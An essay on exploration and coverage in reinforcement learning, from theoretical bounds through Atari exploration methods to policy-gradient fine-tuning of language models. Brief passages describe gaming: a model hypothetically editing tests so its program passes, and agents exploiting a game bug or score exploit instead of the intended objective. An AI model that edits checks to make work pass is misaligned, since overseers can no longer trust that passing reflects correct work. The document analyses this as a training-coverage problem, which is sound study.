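When outcomes are uncertain, seeing the reward may not help. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, covers two such results. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved that some environments with linear optimal values require about 2ᵈ or 2ᴴ samples, whichever is smaller. Wang, Wang and Kakade showed that this holds even if the best action beats every other by a fixed margin. In their environment, only one of about 2ᵈ actions is right, and trying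 the others doesn't reveal which one. Each step also has at least a one-in-four chance of ending the episode. The agent learns something only by choosing the right action or by surviving to the last step, and the chance of surviving a 50-step episode is less than one in a million.

Feature coverage is enough when the transitions are linear, but it can fail when only the value functions are linear. Chaudhry and Ren describe a theorem by Wang, Foster and Kakade in which every policy has a linear value function and a fixed dataset contains data in every feature direction, yet estimating the value of one policy can still take a number of samples exponential in H. The policy being evaluated visits different states from the policy that produced the data, and the resulting errors multiply from step to step.

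### How well one distribution could cover every policy

Xie and colleagues measure the size of an environment without using features. Their *coverability* is the lowest all-policy coverage ratio that any single data distribution could achieve. For each step, they add up the highest probability with which any policy reaches each state-action pair, and they prove that coverability equals the largest of these totals. In the corridor, the largest total comes at step 6, when the agent could be in any of seven states and make either of two moves, so coverability is 14.

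If a lamp in the corridor switches on or off at random before each step, whatever the agent does, the number of states doubles to 16. Each state is half as likely, so coverability is still 14. For the same reason, the coverability of a video game can depend on the game's underlying states rather than the far larger number of possible screen images. Xie and colleagues prove that neither richer observations nor noise outside the agent's control increases coverability.

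Text doesn't benefit in this way because the agent chooses every token, so for each response there is a policy that produces it with certainty. The coverability of ten-token responses is therefore about 10⁴⁷, the number of possible responses. It can be much lower if we only need to cover a restricted set of policies.

Low coverability makes it possible to find a good policy for a reward that the agent observes. Xie and colleagues analysed GOLF, an existing algorithm that keeps every candidate value function that fits the data well and acts on the most optimistic one. If total reward is at most 1, GOLF needs about H²C log|F|/ε² episodes, where C is the coverability and |F| is the number of candidates. GOLF doesn't require the best data distribution as an input, but its candidates must be *complete*. This means that if we take any candidate for the next step, average it over outcomes and add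 the reward, the resulting value function for the current step must also be a candidate.

The proof shows that neglecting some states and actions loses the agent little reward on average. It doesn't show that the agent visits every state and action often enough, so an agent can satisfy this guarantee and still have few data where two goals differ. Xie and colleagues give a separate reward-free version. They also show that single-policy coverage can't replace coverability here, because data from the optimal policy always have perfect single-policy coverage, even where finding that policy is prohibitively hard.

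### What the features leave out

Suppose we drop the coin feature from the corridor and keep only the one for the wall. Cell 5 then has the same feature value whether or not the coin is there. A few visits to the wall cover the only direction in feature space. But the coin goal requires a reward of 1 in cell 5 when the coin is there and 0 when it isn't, and no weight on the wall feature can produce both. If an agent recorded both rewards, least squares would predict a value between them.

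Features can leave out a goal even when they describe every transition exactly. The problem is therefore not limited to cases like the one above, where a theorist could reply that the linear assumption is false and the theorem never applied. Whether the random lamp is lit now has no effect on where anything moves or on whether the lamp will be lit at the next step, so features that ignore it predict all transitions correctly. Suppose the designer wants the agent to take the coin only while the lamp is lit. States that differ only in the lamp have the same features, so no linear reward can express this goal. Xie and colleagues' result for environments with uncontrollable noise excludes such goals by assuming that the reward depends only on the part of the state that the agent can influence.

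Wagenmaker and colleagues note that their method also works for nonlinear rewards if the planner can look up the reward for every state, action and step. A planner given the lamp rule could therefore find a good policy from the same data. An agent that has to infer its reward from experience cannot do this, and its predictions for unvisited states depend entirely on the features.

### Why deep networks fall outside the guarantees

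The exploration methods above need φ before they start, because they use it to decide which directions lack data. In a deep network, the natural candidate for φ is the activations of the last hidden layer, since the output is usually a weighted sum of them. But the network learns these features from the data, and they change with every update. Data that covered every direction under the old features may leave gaps under the new ones.

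Learned features also depend on which differences mattered in training. If the coin is always at the wall during training, a network can predict every reward with one feature that represents both. The training data then cover that feature thoroughly, so the measure of uncertainty does not flag a coin placed elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues mention freezing the features of a pre-trained network as one way to obtain φ. This would stop the features from changing, but it wouldn't make the transitions linear in them. If a network predicts values well, those values are approximately linear in its features. This is the weaker kind of linearity, and the exponential lower bounds still hold under it. Nobody can confirm the stronger kind, linear transitions, from training data alone, since it must hold in every state, including those the agent has never visited.

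An experiment in Chaudhry and Ren's notes suggests that the difference matters in practice. The experimenters took features from the last layer of a network trained to evaluate a particular policy, then used fitted Q-iteration, a standard method, to estimate that policy's value from a fixed dataset. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, they started with a million samples from the policy itself and added data from random behaviour. The estimates became substantially worse as the share of random data grew, even though the data became more varied. The experiment tested value estimates rather than learned goals, and the lower bounds concern worst cases, so neither shows that deep RL must fail. But they show that varied data and features that predict values well aren't enough for a guarantee.

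## How much of a game deep RL visits, and why it can win without visiting more

Deep RL has no coverage guarantee, but researchers can measure how much of an environment an agent visits. Atari games are convenient for this because a program can read the player's position from the game's memory. The best-known test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which each level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Points are rare, and *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) puts successive rewards hundreds of precise actions apart.

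Most deep RL agents find their first reward by accident. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it picks a small share of its moves at random. Until it receives a reward, its estimates contain no information about which actions are better. An Atari controller offers up to 18 actions, so an agent choosing at random among all 18 would get a specific sequence of ten moves right about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

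In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trained a version of DQN on the game for 50 million frames, during which it entered two rooms. A second agent, which also earned an artificial reward for unfamiliar screens, entered 15.

### Rewards for unfamiliar screens

The artificial reward adapts the usual exploration bonus, which shrinks as 1/√n after n visits to a state. Counting fails in a video game because the same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore use a *density model*, a program that learns from past frames and assigns a probability to any new one. They check how much the probability of a frame rises once the model has seen it one more time. If ρ is the probability before and ρ′ the probability after, the *pseudo-count* is

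N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count is the number of earlier visits that would explain the change in probability if the model were simply counting visits. When one more viewing of a familiar frame raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10. When one viewing of a new frame raises its probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the pseudo-count is only about 0.01, because that viewing changed the model's estimate so much. The agent's bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, which is about 0.016 for the familiar frame and 0.35 for the new one.

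In an environment small enough for exact counting, pseudo-counts reduce to real counts and keep the guarantees of real counts. On images, they depend on which frames the density model treats as similar, and Bellemare and colleagues leave open how to choose that similarity well. They tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game where a chicken crosses a road. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two events correctly, but they were much smaller than the real counts and in a different ratio. The model also takes only the current frame as input, so two states that look the same on screen share one count.

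Other bonuses use prediction errors. In random network distillation (RND), a network with fixed random weights turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network's error is the bonus, and it shrinks on frames like those the agent has already seen. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) instead rewards the agent for errors in predicting the result of its action. Bonuses of this kind can keep rewarding an agent for random events. If the corridor's lamp switches on and off at random, an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the lamp could collect it forever without going anywhere new.

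Ecoffet and colleagues describe two more ways bonuses fail. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, and happens to wander into the eastern one. By the time it finishes there, it has used up the bonuses on the path back to the unexplored half of the western maze, and its network may have forgotten the way. They call this *detachment*. In *derailment*, the agent has to repeat a long, exact sequence of moves to return to a promising place, but the random moves it makes to explore keep breaking the sequence. If 5% of its moves are random, it gets through 100 steps without a random move only about 0.6% of the time.

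### Going back before exploring

Go-Explore avoids both failures by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. For each place, it stores the actions that led there, the score so far and a saved copy of the game at that moment. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for places that it has visited seldom or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Return there by restoring the saved game.
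3. Explore by taking up to 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. Add any new places to the archive. If the agent has reached a known place with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

This search uses no neural network. In a second phase, a network learns to play from the screen by practising on the best routes, beginning near the end of a route and gradually moving the starting point back. Ecoffet and colleagues add random disturbances during this phase so that the network learns to handle situations that are not in the recorded routes.

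The archive cannot hold every state, so each entry, called a *cell*, stands for many states. In one version of the algorithm, a general-purpose summary shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel image with eight shades of grey, and screens that shrink to the same image share a cell. With this summary, Go-Explore found an average of 35 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* over 1.2 billion frames and finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In another version, the designers chose the features by hand: the player's approximate position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player had found the keys it was holding. With these features, Go-Explore found 238 rooms across several levels.

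The choice of summary mattered even more in *Pitfall*, which has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms. Many actions lose points, and earlier agents learned to stand still or pace near the start. With the general summary, Go-Explore found about 22 rooms and no reward. When the cells recorded the player's position and room number instead, it found all 255 rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difference to screens that look almost identical but require different actions. The small grey image puts such screens in the same cell, so Go-Explore can record a new place as a cell it has already visited. With a finer summary that used 16 shades, Go-Explore reached up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory.

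The general summary has since improved. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm adjusts the small image's size and number of shades as it explores. Without hand-chosen features, its trained networks averaged 6,954 points on *Pitfall*, slightly more than the average human player's 6,463.

Restoring a saved game requires a simulator that can copy and reload its complete internal state. A physical robot cannot do this. Go-Explore could instead replay the stored actions, but this works only if the same actions always have the same results. Wang and colleagues' theory suggested that choosing where to start is a large advantage, and an experiment with a simulated robot arm shows this in practice. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a given shelf, and it earned a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach each of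 four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same cells never earned a reward, even with 50 times as many frames.

Training in a perfectly repeatable simulator has a drawback, which Ecoffet and colleagues call the busy-highway problem. A search that can replay the same traffic many times will eventually find a lucky gap for running across a highway, and will select this route over the longer one across a bridge. The second phase then receives only routes that no agent could follow reliably in real traffic. The 2021 work includes a variant that trains a network to return to chosen cells, so outcomes can be random throughout training.

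### Every room is far from every state

The *Pitfall* cells with hand-chosen features record only the player's position, to within 16 pixels, and not which of the 32 rewards the player has collected. If the player can collect the rewards in any combination, the cells do not distinguish between about 4.3 billion possible combinations. An agent can therefore visit all 255 rooms after trying only a tiny fraction of them.

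The omission affected the scores. Go-Explore stopped finding new rooms and cells after about 2 billion frames, but its best score kept rising for roughly another billion as it found more profitable routes to cells it already had. Its best routes then averaged 70,264 points out of a possible 112,000. Visiting every room was thus not enough to find the best policy even for the game's own reward, let alone for every reward that someone might choose later. (The networks trained in the 2021 work came closer, with an average of 102,571 points.)

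Broad exploration can still expose a difference between two goals that a narrower search would miss. *Montezuma's Revenge* has a bug in the treasure room at the end of a level. After a certain sequence of actions, the player can stay there indefinitely and collect gems worth 1,000 points each, without moving on to the next level. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level with the general summary, 51 had a highest-scoring route that used this bug. The treasure room is a goal-separating state for an agent that might be pursuing either points or progress through the levels. The two rooms DQN visited contained no evidence about this difference. Ecoffet and colleagues found the bug and filtered out the routes that used it before training their networks.

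### Choosing the reward after exploration

A score or a room count tests coverage only indirectly, whereas Jin and colleagues' protocol tests it directly by choosing the reward only after exploration. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) ran this test with deep networks in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*.

Their method, MaxRenyi, is a form of maximum-entropy exploration that spreads visits over combinations of state and action. If d is the share of visits that a combination receives, the method maximises the *Rényi entropy*

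R(d) = log(Σ dᵅ) / (1 − α)

where the sum runs over all combinations and α is a number between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary (Shannon) entropy. The choice of α determines how strongly the method favours rare combinations. With α = 1/2, the agent receives an artificial reward of 1/√d, so a combination with one visit in a million earns 100 times as much as one with one visit in a hundred. Under ordinary entropy the reward is −log d, and the rare combination earns only three times as much.

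Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much data such a policy must collect for planning under any reward. Without constants and logarithms, it is

(H²SA/ε)^(2β + 2) × H/A episodes, where β = α/(2 − 2α)

For the earlier example with 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this gives 4 × 10¹¹ episodes as α approaches 0, the same as for the second stage of Jin and colleagues' method. The number rises to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ at α = 1/2 and grows without limit as α approaches 1. But α = 0 tended to make training unstable in experiments, so Zhang and colleagues mostly used 1/2. The theorem also assumes policies that maximise the entropy, and they have no proof that their neural-network version finds such policies.

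On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents explored for 200 million steps without access to the score. Each final exploring policy then collected 100 million samples, and a separate algorithm learned a policy for a given reward from these samples alone. When the reward was the game's own score, the learned policies averaged 8,100 points with MaxRenyi's data, 4,740 with RND's, 380 with ICM's and zero with data from random play.

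The researchers then created two new rewards, one giving the agent a point for going from Room 3 to the room below it and the other for going from Room 7 to the room below that. They report that MaxRenyi failed in two of five runs and RND in all five, but give no such count for ICM or random play. In the failure they describe, an agent rewarded for crossing Room 3 first goes to Room 7 for an extra key, then returns to open a door on a longer route. This is a milder failure than never reaching the room, and five runs with two rewards are a small sample. Still, MaxRenyi had visited only slightly more rooms than RND during exploration, so comparing room counts alone would have missed most of the difference between the two datasets.

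A smaller environment, MultiRooms, allowed a more demanding check. Its agent turns, walks and opens doors to get through a series of six rooms, and sees only what is in front of it. Zhang and colleagues picked 20 locations at random, made each one the goal of a separate reward function, and looked at the reward on which the learned policy did worst. With 16,000 recorded samples, MaxRenyi's worst result was 91% of the best possible reward, compared with 57% for a version that spread its visits over states without regard to actions. An agent can visit a state many times and hardly ever try one of the actions there, and the samples it records are then of little use for a reward that depends on that action.

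In the same experiments, agents trained with RND and ICM bonuses explored widely at first but visited fewer distinct combinations later, once they had become familiar with all the states and the bonuses had faded. An agent trained with such a bonus may therefore see most of an environment during training but end with a policy that visits little of it.

### How random play can point to the best move

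*Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN reached only two rooms, is an unusually hard game. Bellemare and colleagues also trained A3C, another deep RL algorithm, on 60 Atari games without an exploration bonus, and it scored at least 50% more than random play on all but 15 of them. In many games, an agent that explores almost at random soon finds useful rewards.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked what makes an environment easy in this way. They built a dataset called BRIDGE from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. All 155 environments are deterministic and start from a fixed state. For each one, they used a program to list every reachable state and what every action does there, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. Some environments have tens of millions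 of states, even with episodes limited to at most 200 steps.

They then ran two standard algorithms for five million steps in each environment. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, found an optimal policy in 95 environments, and DQN found one in 117.

Their proposed explanation starts from an agent that plays at random. Each action in each state has an average total reward if the agent takes that action and then plays at random afterwards. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the highest average is optimal. This holds in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved, but only 24 of the 60 that it did not.

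The corridor with the pressure plate has this property along its best route. An agent that first moves right from cell 4 and then moves at random earns 2.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 if it first moves left. Moving right also has the higher average at each later step while the agent is in cell 5. So an agent can find the best policy from the results of random play, even though random play is a poor policy. It never needs to work out the best move in cell 2, where the coin and wall goals lead to different moves.

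### The effective horizon

Looking one step ahead is not enough in some environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues analyse Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), an algorithm that can look further. At each step of the episode, GORP tries every sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions to the end of the episode, does this m times, and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and goes on to the next step.

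With A actions there are Aᵏ sequences, and GORP plays each one m times at each of the H steps. Every episode is itself H steps long, so the total number of steps is

H² × Aᵏ × m = H² × A^(k + log m), with the logarithm taken to base A

The *effective horizon* is the exponent k + log m, where m is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k is the number of steps of lookahead that makes the exponent smallest. With ten actions, one step of lookahead and 100 repetitions, the effective horizon is 1 + 2 = 3. GORP then needs 2.5 million steps for a 50-step episode. A search that tries every sequence of 50 actions would need more than 10⁵⁰ steps.

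The effective horizon depends strongly on the reward. Suppose an environment is shaped like a tree, so that every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and only one sequence is best. If the agent receives a reward only for completing that sequence, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If instead each correct action earns a point, the better first action stands out after a few random continuations, and the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the episode. This remains true if the agent receives all its points at the end, because the random continuations also run to the end. The tree has roughly Aᴴ states in both cases, but GORP can solve the second while visiting only a tiny fraction of them.

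In the first 50 steps of *Freeway*, a real game, the agent has three actions and the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which implies about 180 million training steps. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN both found an optimal policy in fewer than 1.5 million steps, so the estimate from the effective horizon is more than 100 times too high, but it is far closer than the worst-case bound.

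BRIDGE made it possible to compare such predictions with the number of steps that PPO and DQN actually needed. The table below gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if a bound puts all solved environments in the right order of difficulty. The fourth column gives the median factor by which each bound differed from PPO's number of steps. The last column shows how often a cut-off on the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed within five million steps.

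| Bound | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Correct predictions, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every action sequence | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Visit every state-action pair by random play | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Visit every state-action pair by planned exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Plan a limited number of steps, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
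| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

The second and third rows concern coverage most directly. A random player would take so long to try everything that the resulting bound is typically off from PPO's number of steps by a factor of six million. Planned exploration is much more efficient, and its bound, S × A × H, comes nearest to the actual number of steps. But it is poor at distinguishing easy environments from hard ones. Its predictions of whether PPO succeeds are right 67% of the time, and always predicting success would be right 61% of the time. The effective horizon's advantage is smaller for DQN, where it predicts success correctly 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the random-coverage bound.

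Coverage bounds also fail to explain why some common methods make RL easier. *Reward shaping* adds rewards for intermediate progress without changing which policy is best. It doesn't change the number of states, so a bound based on visiting them all predicts no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and found that changes in the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with changes in the number of steps PPO needed. For DQN, the correlation was only 0.35, while the bound that ignores later rewards had a correlation of 0.70. The effective horizon can also account for a different starting policy if the random moves after the lookahead are replaced with moves by a policy that has already learned from people or from a similar environment. In 82 environments where PPO started from such a policy, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.57.

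These correlations do not prove that PPO and DQN succeed for the same reason as GORP. The effective horizon does not account for a neural network's ability to apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. Researchers can calculate it only for environments small enough to list in full, so for seven full-length Atari games, Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare the algorithms' scores. GORP outscored both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more, which is good for an algorithm that explores entirely at random.

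### Noise and neural networks

GORP memorises a fixed sequence of actions, so it cannot handle environments where the same action can have different results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the BRIDGE environments random by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of these versions, an agent could still get at least 95% of the best possible reward by choosing the action that does best when followed by random play.

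To learn such a policy, they replaced GORP's averages with a neural network's predictions. Their algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), learns the policy one step at a time, following what it has learned so far up to that step and acting at random afterwards. A network learns from these episodes to predict the reward that follows each action under random play. If the algorithm needs to look further ahead, it works backwards through a few steps, training a new prediction at each one that assumes the agent will take the best action at the next step.

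The number of samples now also depends on the gap between the predicted values of the best and next-best actions. If Δ is the smallest such gap in any state and total reward is at most 1, the stochastic effective horizon is k + log(1/Δ²), again with the logarithm to base A and the best choice of k. Halving the gap therefore requires four times as much data, as is usual for detecting a small difference between noisy averages.

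In the experiments, SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and it never succeeded where both failed. It failed in some environments where PPO or DQN succeeded, so the theory doesn't fully explain their performance.

The proof only requires the neural network's predictions to be accurate on average for new samples drawn in the same way as its training data, which neural networks usually achieve. This condition removes the need for the linear transitions and fixed features that earlier guarantees relied on, but it doesn't cover situations the agent rarely or never reaches during training. A network that predicts rewards well along SQIRL's learned route and on random detours from it could be completely wrong elsewhere without violating any assumption.

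### Success on one reward

A deep RL agent can therefore find an optimal policy for one reward with far less data than full coverage requires. The result does not carry over to a second reward in the same environment. In the tree example, a task that rewards each correct action is easy to learn, but a single reward at the end of a different branch may take about Aᴴ attempts to find. Data from the first task would almost certainly not contain that branch.

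A high score also doesn't show that an agent has done what the game's designers wanted. Bellemare and colleagues classify several Atari games, including *Kung-Fu Master* and *Seaquest*, as having a "score exploit", meaning that an agent that explores with occasional random moves can maximise its score without achieving the game's stated objective. The agent's training data may therefore contain no examples of achieving that objective, however high the score.

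## How policy-gradient fine-tuning selects what a language model sees

Developers who fine-tune a language model with RL choose the starting states, because each episode begins with a prompt from their training set. In an Atari game, the program fixes where an episode starts. The language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds one token, and the horizon is the maximum length of a response. Since the reward usually comes only at the end, researchers also treat the task as a *contextual bandit*, a one-step problem in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action.

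### Missing prompts, continuations and replies

A situation can be absent from training because no prompt presented it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek-AI made by applying RL directly to a base model, with prompts from mathematics, coding and logic. R1-Zero was weaker at writing and open-domain question answering, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the narrow focus of its training.

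*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* isolates the effect of the prompt set by using random rewards, which carry no information. When a version of the open model OLMo 3 was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, but its scores fell only from 65% to 62% on a general-knowledge test and from 79% to 77% on an instruction-following test. With a broad mix of 10,000 prompts, all three scores collapsed. The damage was therefore mostly confined to the kind of prompt used in training. Useful rewards may have wider effects than random ones, but the result suggests that training on a narrow prompt set can leave a model's behaviour on other prompts largely unchanged, whether good or bad.

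Even when a prompt appears in training, the model may never write a particular continuation. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that passes a set of tests, and the model can edit the tests. Editing them serves the goal of passing but not the goal of writing a correct program. If no sampled response edits the tests, training neither rewards nor penalises doing so.

A model that uses tools or talks to people also sees text it did not write. A command that lists files might return only harmless names throughout training, then list a file of passwords when a customer runs the model. The model has issued the command thousands of times, but it has never been in the state that follows this reply. Sampling more responses would not help, because the training environment never gives this reply. The developers would have to build an environment that can.

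*DeepSeek-R1* similarly warns that the later R1 model may be limited in longer conversations because most of the roughly 800,000 examples used for its supervised training contain a single exchange.

### One training step

The usual methods for RL fine-tuning are *policy-gradient* methods, which change the network's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, that direction is

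∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) Aₜ]

The average E is over prompts from the training set and responses from the current model, and the sum is over the tokens of a response. Each ∇log π is the change in the weights that makes one token more likely. The *advantage* Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, so the update makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

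DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set. R1-Zero used 32 for each update.
2. Sample a group of responses to each prompt from a recent copy of the model. R1-Zero used groups of 16.
3. Score every response. For R1-Zero, fixed rules checked the answer and the format.
4. Compare each response with its group by calculating its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where std is the standard deviation.
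5. Make every token more likely in the responses with a positive advantage, and less likely in those with a negative one.

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1 point each, a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct response if the model samples it.

PPO, which also trained the game-playing agents in BRIDGE, usually estimates advantages with a second network that predicts the reward from the text so far. Both methods limit how far one batch can change a token's probability. If ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when sampled, PPO maximises the average of

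min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a well-rewarded token that started at 50% gets no further push from this batch once it reaches 60%. A token that started at 1% stops at 1.2%, so in absolute terms the limit is much tighter for rare tokens. DeepSeek-AI used a far looser limit, ε = 10, in the first RL stage of R1. It found that low values cut off the updates for many tokens and made the model worse, while high values could make training unstable.

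### Responses that the model never samples

No computer can average over all possible responses, so the algorithm averages over the ones it samples. A response outside the sample adds no term to this average, so the reward it would have earned doesn't affect the update. Its probability can still change, because all responses depend on the same weights. For example, a model that learns to check its arithmetic in the sampled responses may start checking it in others.

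Consider a response that the model writes once in a million attempts. If the prompt comes up 1,000 times and the model answers it 16 times on each occasion, the chance that the response appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^16,000 ≈ 1.6%

An even chance would take about 693,000 samples, or 43,000 visits to the same prompt. This assumes that the probability stays fixed, but training on other responses could raise or lower it.

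Even a sampled prompt may produce no update from the reward. If all the responses in a GRPO group get the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. The reward then cannot change the weights, though a penalty or bonus that does not depend on it still can. With 16 responses per group, a prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time produces all wrong answers on 85% of visits, and one that it gets right 99% of the time produces all right answers equally often. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore supply most of the training signal. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Once a model always gets full marks on a prompt, the reward on that prompt no longer changes the weights, even if the model gets those marks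 in a way that the developers did not intend.

One might blame all this on small samples, but rare responses would have little influence even if the algorithm could compute the full average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified model with a single prompt, fixed features φ(y) for each response y, and exact gradients. A response's score inside the network, its *logit*, then receives a push from its own reward equal to

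π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖²

plus contributions from other responses with related features. The factor π(y) means that a response with a probability of one in a million gets a millionth of the push that its advantage would otherwise produce.

Shang and colleagues use this to compare two reward functions that differ only on a set of improbable responses. If Δ is the largest difference between the rewards, B is the largest length of a feature vector and T is the training time, the two trained policies stay within a distance ε of each other as long as the set's initial probability is at most

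2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

With Δ, B and T all equal to 1, keeping the policies within 1% of each other requires an initial probability just under one in a million. If training lasts twice as long, the required probability falls to about four in a hundred billion, so the theorem is of little use for long runs. For shorter runs, it implies that training on either of two goals that disagree only about responses this rare produces almost the same model.

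### How training narrows its own data

Each update changes what the model will sample next. *Entropy* is the usual measure of how widely the model spreads its choices. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in *nats*, and e raised to the entropy gives the effective number of options. If a model chooses one token with probability 90% and another with probability 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats, or about 1.4 options. Raising the common token to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20 nats, while raising the rare token to 20% increases it to 0.50 nats.

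Cui and colleagues derive the general rule. For small updates, and assuming that each token in each state has its own adjustable logit, the entropy in state s changes by approximately

−η Cov(log π(a | s), π(a | s) A(s, a))

where η is the learning rate and the covariance runs over possible tokens a. It tends to be positive when the tokens that the model already prefers also lead to better results. Since a capable base model is usually more often right when it is confident, ordinary training tends to reduce entropy.

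They measured the decline in 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and coding without an entropy bonus or a penalty for leaving the base model. Over 2,400 updates, 73% of the total entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200. By update 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. Entropy ended near zero. Performance R and entropy H closely followed the curve

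R = −a exp(H) + b

with constants a and b for each model and dataset. When H reaches zero, the curve predicts a ceiling of b − a, however long training continues. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, since researchers using other models or data from outside the current policy saw different patterns.

The covariance explanation has held up fairly well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the approximation predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of a model, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. A result in *UloRL* (2025) is also consistent with the explanation. When the researchers stopped training on tokens that the model already predicted with high confidence in correct responses, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025)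 argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate is distorted because it treats different states as equivalent. This matters for choosing which tokens to adjust, but it does not cast doubt on the measured fall in entropy.

Low entropy also doesn't show that the model has good reason to be certain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models that lose more entropy are more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence is a worse guide to their accuracy.

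The narrowing can even favour a mediocre response over a better one. Suppose the best response earns 1 point and has probability 0.1%, a mediocre one earns half a point and has probability 20%, and everything else earns nothing. The average reward is 0.101, so both responses have positive advantages. If their features are unrelated, then under Shang and colleagues' formula the mediocre response's logit grows about 90 times faster, because that response is much more common. They prove that favouring the mediocre response in this way can delay progress for an arbitrarily long time.

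### What bonuses and penalties change

An *entropy bonus* adds a reward for spreading probability over more tokens. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve on the other methods they compared it with.

The exploration bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge* reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. An entropy bonus rewards random choices in the states the model already reaches, whether or not those choices lead anywhere useful. This is a poor way to reach a specific alternative in a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being replaced by an arbitrary one, only about one response in 23,000 has no replacements. DeepSeek-AI had a similar problem in the second RL stage of R1, where it reduced the *temperature*, which controls how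 random the sampling is, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values made the text incoherent.

A *KL penalty* discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one from which training started. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's responses, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. If the algorithm maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, the ideal result is

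π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

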